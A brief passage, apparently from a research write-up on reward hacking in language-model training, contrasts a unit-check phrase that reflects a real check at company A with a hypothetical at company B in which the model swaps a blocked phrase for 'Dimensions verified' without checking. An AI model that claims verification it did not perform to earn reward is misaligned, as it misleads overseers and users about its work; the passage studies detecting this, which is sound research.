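At company A, the line adds almost nothing to the reward by itself. It spread because the model actually compares the units before writing it and corrects answers whose units don't match. Deleting the line from a finished response leaves those corrections in place, but blocking it during training discourages the check, and accuracy falls from 69% to 61%. This is therefore benign convergence, although the matched comparison alone might have suggested that the line was useless.

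The retraining result could easily have been less clear. If company B's model had replaced the blocked line with "Dimensions verified" and accuracy had stayed at 49%, the developers might have wrongly decided that the original line was harmless. They could have caught the mistake by attaching the new phrase to wrong answers and measuring the false positive rate again.
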